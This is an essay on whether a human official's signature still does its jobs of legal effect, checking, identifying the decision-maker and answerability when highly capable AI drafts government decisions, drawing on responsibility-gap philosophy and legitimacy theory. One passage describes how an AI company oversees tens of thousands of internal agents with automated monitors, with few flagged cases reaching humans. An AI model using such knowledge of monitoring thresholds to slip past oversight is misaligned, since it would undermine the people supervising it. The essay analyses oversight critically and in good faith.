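# Whether Human Sign-Off Survives Government by Highly Capable AI

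## What an official's signature does and what capable AI changes

Many government decisions about a person take effect when an official signs them. A caseworker signs a pension award, an inspector signs a licence, and a minister signs a deportation order. *Sign-off* is a formal act by which an identified person approves a decision so that it takes effect. The *named signatory* is the official whose approval goes on the record and who will have to answer for the decision. A click in a case-management system counts as sign-off if the system records who clicked.

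Governments now use AI systems to score, sort and draft official decisions, and they usually assure the public that a person will still approve the result. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes a version of this assurance law by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. The value of the assurance depends on what a signature is meant to do, and people use signatures for more than one purpose.

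### The four jobs of a signature

An official's signature turns a draft into a decision with legal effect, under which a claimant can draw money or lodge an appeal. It is also evidence that someone checked the decision, and it identifies who made it and who is answerable for it. *Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a tribunal or a parliamentary committee. When one official reads the file, decides and signs, the signature serves all four purposes, and there is little reason to distinguish them.

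They are easily separated, however. In an invented case, a man with a spinal injury applies for a disability benefit. An AI system reads his medical records, scores his capacity for work and recommends refusal. An official, Ms Hall, signs the refusal.

Suppose Ms Hall signs the refusal without opening the file, in a batch with two hundred others. Unless a rule requires her to read it, the refusal binds the man exactly as a careful one would. He receives no money, and his time to appeal starts to run. Her signature has legal effect even though she has checked nothing. Suppose instead that she spends an hour on the file, telephones the man's doctor and concludes that the refusal is right, but her authority to sign refusals lapsed last month. She has checked the case thoroughly, but a tribunal may still set the refusal aside without considering the man's spinal condition.

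An official's signature also doesn't show who made the decision. If the department refuses every claimant who scores below fifteen points, Ms Hall can confirm that the system has read the records correctly before she signs, but she has no choice to make. The people who set the threshold and the weights, perhaps two years earlier, made the decision, and their names do not appear on the letter. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible outcomes when officials and designers settled the real trade-offs earlier. He argues that more review at the end of the process does not fix this, because many troubling outcomes come from systems that work exactly as their designers intended, leaving no malfunction for a reviewer to find.

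Answerability can be missing even when the other elements are present. Suppose Ms Hall has the authority, reads the file and makes a real choice, but a statute bars any appeal, so nobody can make her explain it. She can also be made to answer for a decision she neither examined nor made, as when she signs the batch unopened, a newspaper finds the man a year later, and the department disciplines her. Whether she can truly owe an answer in such a case is a philosophical question. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

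The batch of two hundred comes close to *ceremonial sign-off*, which is approval that the rules require but that the signatory gives without examining the decision and could not realistically withhold. Both conditions matter, because if Ms Hall was free to open any file and refuse to sign it, she was careless, which her managers can correct. If her targets left no time to open files, or her superiors overruled everyone who objected, the office itself had made her signature meaningless. FedScoop's commentary *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* lists what a reviewer may lack while still meeting the formal requirement: information, expertise, time and institutional support. The first three affect whether she can examine a decision, and the last affects whether she can refuse it.

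### Approval, veto, stopping and goals

Approving each decision is one way to keep an official involved. The alternatives differ most obviously in what happens when the official does nothing.

Under *affirmative approval*, a decision takes effect only once a person approves it, so if Ms Hall falls ill, unsigned refusals pile up and claimants wait. Under a *veto*, a decision takes effect unless a person rejects it in time, so the refusals would go out while she was away. A veto therefore prevents these delays, but the record doesn't show whether an official read the file and agreed or never read it.

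*Stop authority* is the power to halt an entire running system. A director who learns that the system misreads spinal scans can use it to switch the scoring off, though it doesn't help an individual claimant. FedScoop lists the power to suspend a deployment among the things that make oversight real. Someone who reviews single cases rarely has that power.

Under *goal-level sign-off*, a person approves an AI system's objectives and limits in advance, and nobody signs the individual decisions. In the benefits office, a minister might sign the fifteen-point threshold, the list of evidence the system may use and the rules for when it must hand a case to a person. Santoro's own remedy is similar. He wants governments to fix in advance what a system may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone and when they must review it or shut it down.

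Most public discussion uses two looser phrases. A *human in the loop* must act before the process can finish, which amounts to affirmative approval. A *human on the loop* watches the system run by itself and may intervene, either with a veto or by stopping it. Usage is careless, though. The prevailing assumption, as Santoro describes it, is that responsibility stays with humans if a person reviews outputs, approves recommendations or merely retains the authority to override. These are three different arrangements, and in the last the person may never look at anything.

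### Three pressures

A signature's four jobs can separate without advanced AI, for example in a busy office that rubber-stamps documents. More capable systems make this more likely because they produce long pieces of work faster and in greater numbers, with reasoning that people may not be able to follow.

The best-known measure of the first comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a large set of software tasks, times them, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company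 Anthropic, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. The model's result is therefore a lower bound, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes as "at least" 16 hours.

The sixteen-hour horizon measures how long the work takes a human. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR, so an official may receive two working days of expert labour the same afternoon. Redoing the work to check it would take the official the full two days. Checking usually takes less time than doing, and how much less matters a good deal. However, an agent fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work than on its tidy, automatically scored problems. Assessing a disputed medical history is messy work. The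 horizon does not show that a system could run a benefits office for two days, and the failures are a reason to want a check.

Programmers already face this difficulty. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. Development is also speeding up. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported an outside finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. The underlying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), deserves some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

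The clearest current example of the numbers involved also comes from a company rather than a ministry. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it oversees its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main ones. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about fifty of those reached a human.

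These are Anthropic's own numbers, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures of this kind. They describe research and programming, where many of the billion decisions were presumably tiny. Machines check actions before they happen, and people see a small part of what other machines have picked out for them. No one at Anthropic signs off on each action, which would probably be impossible with 30,000 agents running.

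The third pressure is on understanding. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not yet made public. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. The average result took computing effort equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI conceded that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

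Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing the watchdog Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Experts could therefore still follow the results well enough to argue about them, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT told reporters that he expected most to prove correct or repairable. But Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He was a specialist reading in his own field, and an official asked to approve an AI system's tax model or flood plan would usually have less expertise in the subject.

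An official could let Lean certify the reasoning and sign on the strength of the certificate, but the certificate may not apply to the argument the official reads. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean check attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. If so, a reader who trusted the certificate would have been right that a proof existed but wrong about which one. A later claim, on a problem in quantum physics, is getting affirmative approval in its purest form. OpenAI has left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists,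 who have only this one document to read and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

Answers are also easier to verify in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can often check which. No program can verify in that way that a man with a spinal injury is fit for work, or that fifteen points was the right threshold.

### How many officials it takes

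The number of officials a ministry needs for review is the number of decisions it makes a year, times the time spent reviewing each one, divided by the hours one official works a year. This example uses assumed round figures for all inputs, including one million decisions a year and 1,600 working hours per official.

| Time on each decision | Hours of review a year | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
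| 16 hours (redoing long expert work) | 16,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 minutes | 333,333 | about 208 |
| 1 minute | 16,667 | about 10 |
| 20 seconds | 5,556 | about 3.5 |

An official can read a modest file in twenty minutes, but only a name and a recommendation in twenty seconds. The difference between the two rows is about 205 salaries, and a government that bought an AI system to save money will notice the added expense.

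With a fixed staff of ten, each of the million decisions gets just under a minute of review. If the number of decisions doubles, each gets 29 seconds. Sign-off can therefore become ceremonial without anyone choosing it, simply because a finance department keeps headcount the same while the caseload grows. At the scale of Anthropic's platform, reviewing a billion decisions in one month at twenty seconds each would occupy more than 41,000 full-time reviewers.

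The same 3.5 officials could instead spend a full twenty minutes on one file in sixty and leave the other fifty-nine unread. That would be a real check on a sample, and it might teach the ministry more about its system than a glance at every file. But it would do nothing for the other fifty-nine claimants, whose letters would still carry a signature. The calculation also doesn't measure the quality of review, since an official with twenty minutes for a file may still defer to the machine.

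None of this threatens the signature's legal effect, because a legislature can attach that effect to a click, a seal or an official's silence. The other three jobs depend on what the signatory knew, what she could have refused, and what she can explain a year later and to whom, all of which can be investigated. The questions to answer with evidence are which of the four jobs survive when officials have less time and the reasoning is harder to follow, and whether a veto, a stop power or a signature on the goals can do any job that a signature on the decision no longer does.

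## Whether signing makes a person answerable for a machine's decision

Suppose the department discovers a year later that the refusal letter Ms Hall signed was wrong and that the man with the spinal injury could not work. He wants someone to explain what happened, and he may want someone to blame. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone can be to blame for a machine's mistakes, and their arguments help to show how far Ms Hall's signature makes her answerable for the refusal.

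### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for learning machines. His argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is justly to blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
2. Nobody who builds or operates a learning machine can predict or control its particular actions well enough to meet that standard.
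3. Therefore nobody is justly to blame for those actions.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manual describes what a device will do, and a person who uses the device as described accepts responsibility for the results. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This division doesn't fit a learning machine, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned since it left the factory. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the thirty-fourth floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. In his view, knowing that nearly all lifts perform well doesn't help, because a statistic can't guarantee how a particular ride will go.

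The first premise applies to officials as much as to anyone, but the second is harder to apply to them. No person reviews the lift's choice before the executive misses the meeting, whereas under affirmative approval the refusal has no effect until Ms Hall signs it. She doesn't have to predict the system's recommendation, because it is on her screen. She may not even need to know how the system reached it, if she can establish from the file whether the man is fit for work.

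Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He concedes that a human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he says the machine is meant for places that have no expert, and that with an expert beside every machine "nobody would need the machine in the first place." That goes too far, because a machine is worth having whenever checking its work takes less effort than doing it. But he also lists conditions under which supervision fails, and these fit a busy benefits office rather well. A person cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she does, or one that handles too many variables too quickly for her to follow. He also counts supervision as impossible when nobody can afford it. With twenty seconds per file, Ms Hall may be free to refuse to sign, but she has no basis for deciding when to refuse.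 She has some control but almost no knowledge, and the first premise requires both.

Ms Hall does know that she hasn't read the file. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians. They think the same of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. By this reasoning, Ms Hall could be to blame for signing without reading the file, provided that she had a real alternative. If she had none because of her targets, whoever set them is to blame instead.

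Suppose ten officials share a million decisions a year, so that each signs 100,000. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, each official signs a thousand wrong ones. Ms Hall cannot tell which they are, but the director who approved the system can know the error rate and decide whether the department should accept it. The statistical knowledge that Matthias sets aside is therefore enough to make someone culpable for the policy, even where nobody is culpable for a particular refusal. Matthias similarly concedes that a manufacturer of the lifts may be responsible for selling them without a proper warning.

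### Four gaps and one signature

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, which have different causes and can occur even with systems that do not learn. The last column of the table shows how each gap applies to an official's signature.

| Gap | What is missing | What a signature can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Identify a candidate, who deserves blame only if she had knowledge and control |
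| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | Very little, unless the signatory understands the recommendation |
| Public accountability | A public official who can explain and justify her conduct to a forum that may impose consequences | Settle who must appear before the forum |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Remind the signatory of her duty |

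The culpability gap is older than AI. Large organisations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no individual seems to deserve the blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors, including the software supplier and whoever provided the data, and makes the outcome harder for any of them to foresee. A signature identifies one contributor, which is useful for an investigation but does not show that the person deserved blame.

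A signature does more for public accountability, which is the same thing as answerability, because it tells a tribunal whom to call. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how computerised administration shifts discretion from caseworkers to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data. Many of them work for private companies that do not answer to parliament and may prefer to keep their methods secret. A tribunal that calls Ms Hall can therefore learn what she did with the file, but someone else has to explain the fifteen-point threshold. Her signature closes half of this accountability gap, and it could make the other half harder to close if the tribunal is satisfied with her testimony alone.

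Active responsibility concerns conduct before anything goes wrong. People may fail in it because they don't know they have a duty, or because they know and cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who understand the law of war but cannot use a new weapon lawfully because they lack the training or the strength to resist their superiors. A signature line may make people aware of their duty, but Ms Hall probably doesn't need that, since she knows she ought to read the files. The signature line cannot give her time to read them, and it may weaken the sense of duty among engineers who have come to think of her as the safeguard.

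Better explanations from the system would help with some of this, but less than one might expect, because a complex system may be understandable only afterwards, and only to a few specialists with plenty of time. Their understanding can help an inquiry, but not the official who had to decide on the day.

### Agreeing to take the blame

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes that someone might agree to take the blame even if nobody deserves it. The paper replies to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued against robot soldiers that choose their own ends. Sparrow argued that punishing a robot is pointless if it cannot suffer, and that punishing a programmer or commander who did not control it is unfair. He concluded that armies should not use such robots, because the ethics of war requires that someone be responsible.

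Champagne and Tonkens accept most of this but think Sparrow missed an option. A person of high enough rank, perhaps a president or a general, could agree beforehand, as a condition of holding office, to accept blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It needs no causal link between the person and the act apart from the agreement. Their nearest precedent is a ship's captain, who answers for her officers' conduct as part of the job, even when nobody can trace that conduct back to her. Consent is supposed to distinguish the arrangement from scapegoating, and the person who signs would also receive the praise when the robots behave well.

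The practical appeal of requiring a signature is that it gives the person deciding a reason to be careful. A general who will be punished if the robots commit a massacre has a strong reason to test them first, and if she is too uneasy to sign, she should not deploy them. If nobody will sign, Champagne and Tonkens conclude that nobody should use the robots. They were writing about hypothetical machines and expressly excluded the semi-autonomous weapons of their time, for which they thought ordinary human responsibility was enough. A benefits system looks more like those weapons than like the hypothetical machines. Still, a government that promises a named signatory for decisions she cannot foresee is asking her to accept responsibility for almost anything the system decides.

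But accepting punishment does not make a person deserve it. Suppose a minister signs the cheque, has the system properly tested and follows good advice, and it still goes wrong. Blame is a response to fault, and she has committed none. If she skipped the tests, she is at fault and deserves blame whether or not she signed. Critics of the proposal conclude that signing either fails to make her blameworthy or isn't needed to. Champagne and Tonkens consider a related objection, that people are responsible only for acts they caused, and reply that automated warfare may be a good place to give up that requirement. This doesn't answer the objection about fault, because giving up the requirement doesn't show that the careful minister did anything wrong.

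A signature can create liability. A minister can agree to resign or lose a bonus if the system's errors exceed a certain level, and parliament can hold her to it even if no one believes she behaved badly. This gives her a reason to be careful and shows victims that someone faces consequences. The arrangement becomes harder to defend as the penalty grows, since a prison sentence implies that the person serving it did something wrong.

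It also matters who would accept such terms. Champagne and Tonkens suggested asking serving officers, and thought the answers alone might halt the development of these weapons. They answered the cynical objection that a new volunteer would appear after every disaster by saying that people in visible positions usually learn from their predecessors' disgrace. Their bargain exchanges freedom for the prestige of high office, which a minister may find reasonable, but Ms Hall gets no prestige. Champagne and Tonkens also hold that someone forced into the agreement is not liable under it, and that responsibility arguably passes to whoever forced her. If Ms Hall would lose her job by declining to sign, their theory gives her a good case for passing the blame to her superiors.

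A government could let officials freely decline responsibility for a machine's decisions, which would avoid the question of whether they were pressured into accepting it, but the government could not then promise that anyone would be responsible. If it instead made accepting responsibility a condition of the post, an official would choose freely only when she took the job, before she knew which systems the department would buy.

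### Answerable without fault

A milder proposal replaces blame with a duty to explain. On this view, a person who took part in developing or using a system can make herself answerable for its harm by declaring that she is, even after the harm has happened. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argued that many such people are answerable without any declaration. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault.

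Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but if he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time. They are entitled to ask him what happened, and a short answer may be enough, such as that he took every care and still failed. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but admits that the argument isn't conclusive. Other philosophers deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement, though they could still say that he ought to speak to the parents out of decency.

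If Kiener is right, Ms Hall is answerable to the man for the refusal, even though she signed the batch unread. The refusal needed her signature, and her post obliges her to guard against wrongful refusals. She couldn't avoid this by saying that a colleague would have signed if she hadn't. Kiener holds that only the person who actually brought about an outcome is answerable for it, not people who stood ready to do so but never had to.

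The same reasoning applies to many other people. Whoever wrote the software, chose the threshold or approved the purchase also contributed to the refusal, and most of them had some duty of care. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He also rejects the idea that each person has less responsibility when more people share it. Several people can be fully answerable for one outcome, so a department is wrong to treat Ms Hall's signature as moving responsibility from itself to her.

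Kiener's theory makes answerability easy to establish, partly because he says a person can answer without giving a sophisticated account of what happened. That seems right for the lorry driver, but a man who wants to appeal has to know why he scored twelve and not sixteen. Ms Hall might truthfully answer that she had twenty seconds and trusted the score. A parliamentary committee might learn a great deal from that answer, but it does not justify the refusal. She can therefore be answerable for signing even if she cannot explain or justify the decision.

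### The person nearest the machine

When many people are answerable, the public may settle for blaming the first one it finds. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that runs it.

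Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a similar case. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its sensing system failed. A human operator was on board to take over if necessary, and in 2020 prosecutors charged her over the death. The car would have responded if she had intervened, so in a narrow sense she had control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too simple. Uber had chosen to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the Arizona authorities had made the tests possible in order to attract technology companies. They argue that both Uber and the authorities bear some moral culpability and owe the family and the public an explanation.

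The operator may still have been at fault. She was there to intervene, and Uber's fault doesn't cancel any fault of hers. How far she was a crumple zone depends on what a person in her seat could reasonably have done, including whether anyone had studied and trained the abilities the job required. Ms Hall has one advantage over the operator, which is time to think. The operator had to notice a failure while it was happening, whereas a refusal takes effect only when the official signs it. But a department that gives Ms Hall two hundred files and a target has taken most of that time away.

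### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy is *meaningful human control*, a theory that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. Engineers usually say that a person controls a machine if her actions reliably cause its behaviour, as when a driver brakes and the car slows. The theory requires more than this, with two conditions that the whole arrangement of people, software and rules must meet.

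*Tracking* requires that the arrangement respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The software need not contain any moral principles, because the humans in the arrangement can respond to those reasons and facts. *Tracing* requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system know enough about what it can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does, and be able to live up to that role.

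Suppose now that Ms Hall no longer sees the man's medical records. The system condenses three hundred pages into half a page and recommends refusal, and she reads the half page carefully. The summary omits a letter from the man's doctor explaining that he cannot sit for more than twenty minutes, which the law treats as a reason to pay him. Ms Hall sees only what the system selected, so if it overlooked the letter when it scored him, she cannot correct the mistake, however careful she is and however well she knows the law. On this point the arrangement fails tracking, even though she read everything she was given and could have refused to sign.

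The department might improve the arrangement while keeping the summaries. It could let claimants read and correct the summary before anyone decides, or have officials read a sample of complete files and report what the summaries miss. Either change would give the doctor's letter another way to affect the result.

Tracing gives a different result. Ms Hall probably doesn't know how often the summaries omit something important, so she fails the first test. Someone in the department's data team may know the rate exactly. If that person also accepts responsibility for the system and has the power to act on it, the arrangement satisfies tracing, even though that person's name isn't on the letter. The theory requires a suitable person somewhere in the chain, but that person doesn't have to be the signatory. A decision could even satisfy both conditions without any individual's signature.

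The required qualities may also be spread among different people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe car accidents for which nobody is to blame because the managers and designers could have prevented them but weren't motivated to, while the drivers were motivated but lacked the skill. In the benefits office, the data team may understand the summaries but never think about the claimants, while Ms Hall worries about the claimants but knows nothing about the summaries. A signature from either would be of limited use. Ms Hall's would mean more if the department told her the omission rate, gave her access to the records and let her send back a summary she distrusted.

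The conditions don't specify which reasons are "relevant" or how much knowledge is "sufficient", so somebody has to decide. A finance ministry wants the system to respond to the cost of paying claimants who could work, and the man wants it to respond to his pain. Both are human reasons, and the theory by itself doesn't rank them. The theory is most useful for finding arrangements that clearly fail the conditions, such as one in which nobody knows what the summaries omit.

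### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers think the responsibility gap is a false alarm. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) observes that anger at a car for breaking down is misplaced. It argues that we should regard AI systems with the same detachment, and that they therefore leave our practice of holding people responsible intact. This is a useful warning to Ms Hall's department against saying that "the system" refused the claim, but it doesn't tell the man which of the humans he should be angry with.

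Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be culpable for some harms caused by AI, but deny that this is new or especially troubling. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates that. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller think society should reduce a technology's total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and tolerate only as much failure as is technically unavoidable. If society does this, they see no further moral problem in a harm for which nobody is culpable.

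Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable and that blame should not be pursued regardless of the harm it does. They cite the philosopher John Danaher's warning that the desire for a culprit may lead people to look for a scapegoat. But they object to letting experts set the standard of reasonable care for AI, because experts would then be judging their own conduct. Engineers have a settled idea of reasonable care in building a bridge, but the standard for AI is still in dispute. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying exclusively on what the profession considers acceptable.

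*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap around autonomous weapons results from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices and is not inherent in the technology. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who expects autonomous weapons to distinguish targets more accurately than humans and so comply better with the law of war. It objects that militaries mostly combine humans and machines in teams, so treating them as competitors misdescribes how militaries work. Ms Hall and the software also work together in the benefits office, so an error rate for either alone doesn't show how they perform together or who should answer for the result.

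The institutional argument seems to me too strong as a claim about every system, since some outcomes may surprise even a careful organisation. But it fits the benefits office well, because a department chooses its targets, its staffing, what its officials may see, and what happens to the claimant after a mistake. The man can get his arrears and an apology even if nobody deserves punishment, and he may care more about the money than about finding a culprit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of schemes that only compensate, because an organisation that can easily afford to pay has less reason to prevent the next error. Preventing it requires someone who can find out why the refusal happened and has the power to change the system, and that person is rarely the official who signed the letter.

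## Whether approving what one cannot understand makes a decision legitimate

Suppose the refusal was correct. The man with the spinal injury could do a desk job, the benefit is only for people who cannot work, and a careful doctor would have agreed with the score. Nobody has a mistake to answer for. He may still object that a machine settled whether he would have an income and that Ms Hall signed without being able to follow its reasoning, so nobody with a right to decide really decided. His complaint is about *legitimacy*, which gives a public body the right to exercise power over people, including those who dislike the result.

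The dispute is whether an official's approval can lend her authority to a decision whose reasons she does not understand. A decision can be legal without being legitimate. Legitimacy also differs from public acceptance, which surveys can measure, because people sometimes put up with a government that has no right to rule them.

### An unbroken chain of authority

On one view, Ms Hall's approval is enough to make the decision legitimate, because her authority comes from her position. Voters elect a parliament, parliament passes a benefits law and supports a minister, and the minister's department gives Ms Hall the power to decide claims. Each step passes authority on, and none requires anyone to understand the details. Most voters never read the benefits law, and the minister has never heard of the man. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI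 in Bureaucracies*, describe public administration in similar terms. Building on the sociologist Max Weber, they treat a bureaucracy as a network of people who answer for what they do, and argue that in a democracy its legitimacy depends on chains of responsibility that lead back to elected representatives.

An AI system has no place in such a chain, because nobody elected it or appointed it to an office. Ms Hall's signature seems to solve this problem. The system's recommendation has no authority of its own, but signing it makes it her decision, much as royal assent turns a bill into law. The chain then runs through her to parliament and the voters.

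The view is attractive because it quickly settles who may decide, and it doesn't make a decision's authority depend on how clearly an official was thinking at the time. American constitutional law has recently moved in its direction. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect expert agencies from the President's power of dismissal. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the ruling as part of an effort to place authority where the public can see who holds it.

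Caputo uses the word *scrutability* for how easily outsiders can understand what government does. They may want to know who is responsible for an action, or the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind it. A clear chain of command shows who is responsible but may not make the rest any clearer. Caputo agrees with the Court that government has become too hard to follow, but he observes that a technical question stays technical when a different institution takes it over.

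A further weakness of the chain is that every appointment in it would still be valid if the scoring software developed a fault and produced scores at random, and Ms Hall signed the results. A defender of the view will reply that parliament gave her the power to decide whether claimants can work, and that signing random scores does not exercise that power. This is a good reply, but it means that her authority covers only a certain kind of decision, so she needs some way to tell whether a recommendation is of that kind before she adopts it. She need not follow every step of the calculation, but she needs grounds for believing that the system assessed the man's capacity for work and not, say, his likelihood of appealing. So even the authorisation view requires some understanding, and the disagreement is about how much is required and who must have it.

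### What the governed may ask to know

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argued in 2016 that public decisions need more understanding than they are likely to get. *Algocracy* is rule in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions. Danaher did not mean that computers would seize power. Officials may keep their posts and their powers of review while the software determines what they see and which choices are practical. His argument is short:

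1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
3. Therefore reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He separates this worry from the more familiar one about privacy. A department could get everyone's consent to use their data and still reach decisions that nobody can understand.

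Danaher's example is Amazon's warehouses, where a program assigns each item to whichever shelf has space. The workers know the company does this to save room and time. But books sit beside kitchen goods in an order no human could remember, so workers can find nothing without directions from the computer. Danaher expects public administration to develop in the same way, through a series of changes that each look sensible because the new system is faster or more accurate. Ms Hall's half-page summaries are a small step in this direction. She knows what they are for, but with two hundred files a day she could no longer do her job without them.

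The hard part of the argument is deciding how much people need to understand. Danaher considers a program that selects taxpayers for investigation. He thinks taxpayers should be able to criticise the factors the program relies on, though they don't need every detail of the computation. If they knew only that it finds likely evaders, the state would be using its coercive power on grounds they cannot examine. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which nobody has to be able to analyse each output, provided that the framework behind the outputs is public and gives reasons an ordinary audience can understand.

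Some uses of AI in the benefits office would meet this standard. If the department publishes a scheme that awards points for limits on sitting, walking and lifting, the man can see which finding lost him the benefit and send in evidence against it, even if a neural network read his medical records. He could not do this with a system that predicts from three hundred pages that people like him usually find work, using correlations nobody has identified. Danaher accepts that understandable systems are possible in principle but doubts that governments will get them, because suppliers protect trade secrets, systems that learn from data often give no reasons for their results, and each new program has to work with many older ones. These are good reasons to expect opaque systems, but a legislature could overcome at least the first by refusing to buy secret software.

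Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the public rather than the person who receives the decision. He defends a *publicity requirement* that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. They can determine this only if the people in power can explain their decisions, so Lazar concludes that democracy imposes some duties of explanation. An explanation must give its audience a justified understanding. Feeling that one understands is not enough, since, as Lazar remarks, QAnon followers no doubt think they understand American politics. What counts as a good explanation also depends on what the audience wants to do with it. The man needs to know what evidence would change the result, while a parliamentary committee wants to know how the system treats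 spinal injuries in general.

Lazar's example of COMPAS is particularly awkward for the authorisation view. COMPAS is a risk-scoring program that informs US decisions about whether to detain people before trial. Its maker, Northpointe, keeps the method secret. Lazar writes that in the past, no individual could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions except through legislation or the courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do it by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Judges would still make the orders with the same authority as before, but someone outside their chains of authority would have changed the results.

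Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari also base their doubts about AI in public authority on publicity. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which draws on their work, holds that the public must be able to understand and evaluate the reasoning behind decisions, and that the complexity of machine learning makes this difficult. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* attributes a more practical test to the three philosophers, under which an authority must be able to connect an outcome to the relevant facts and applicable rules in a way that is accessible to those affected.

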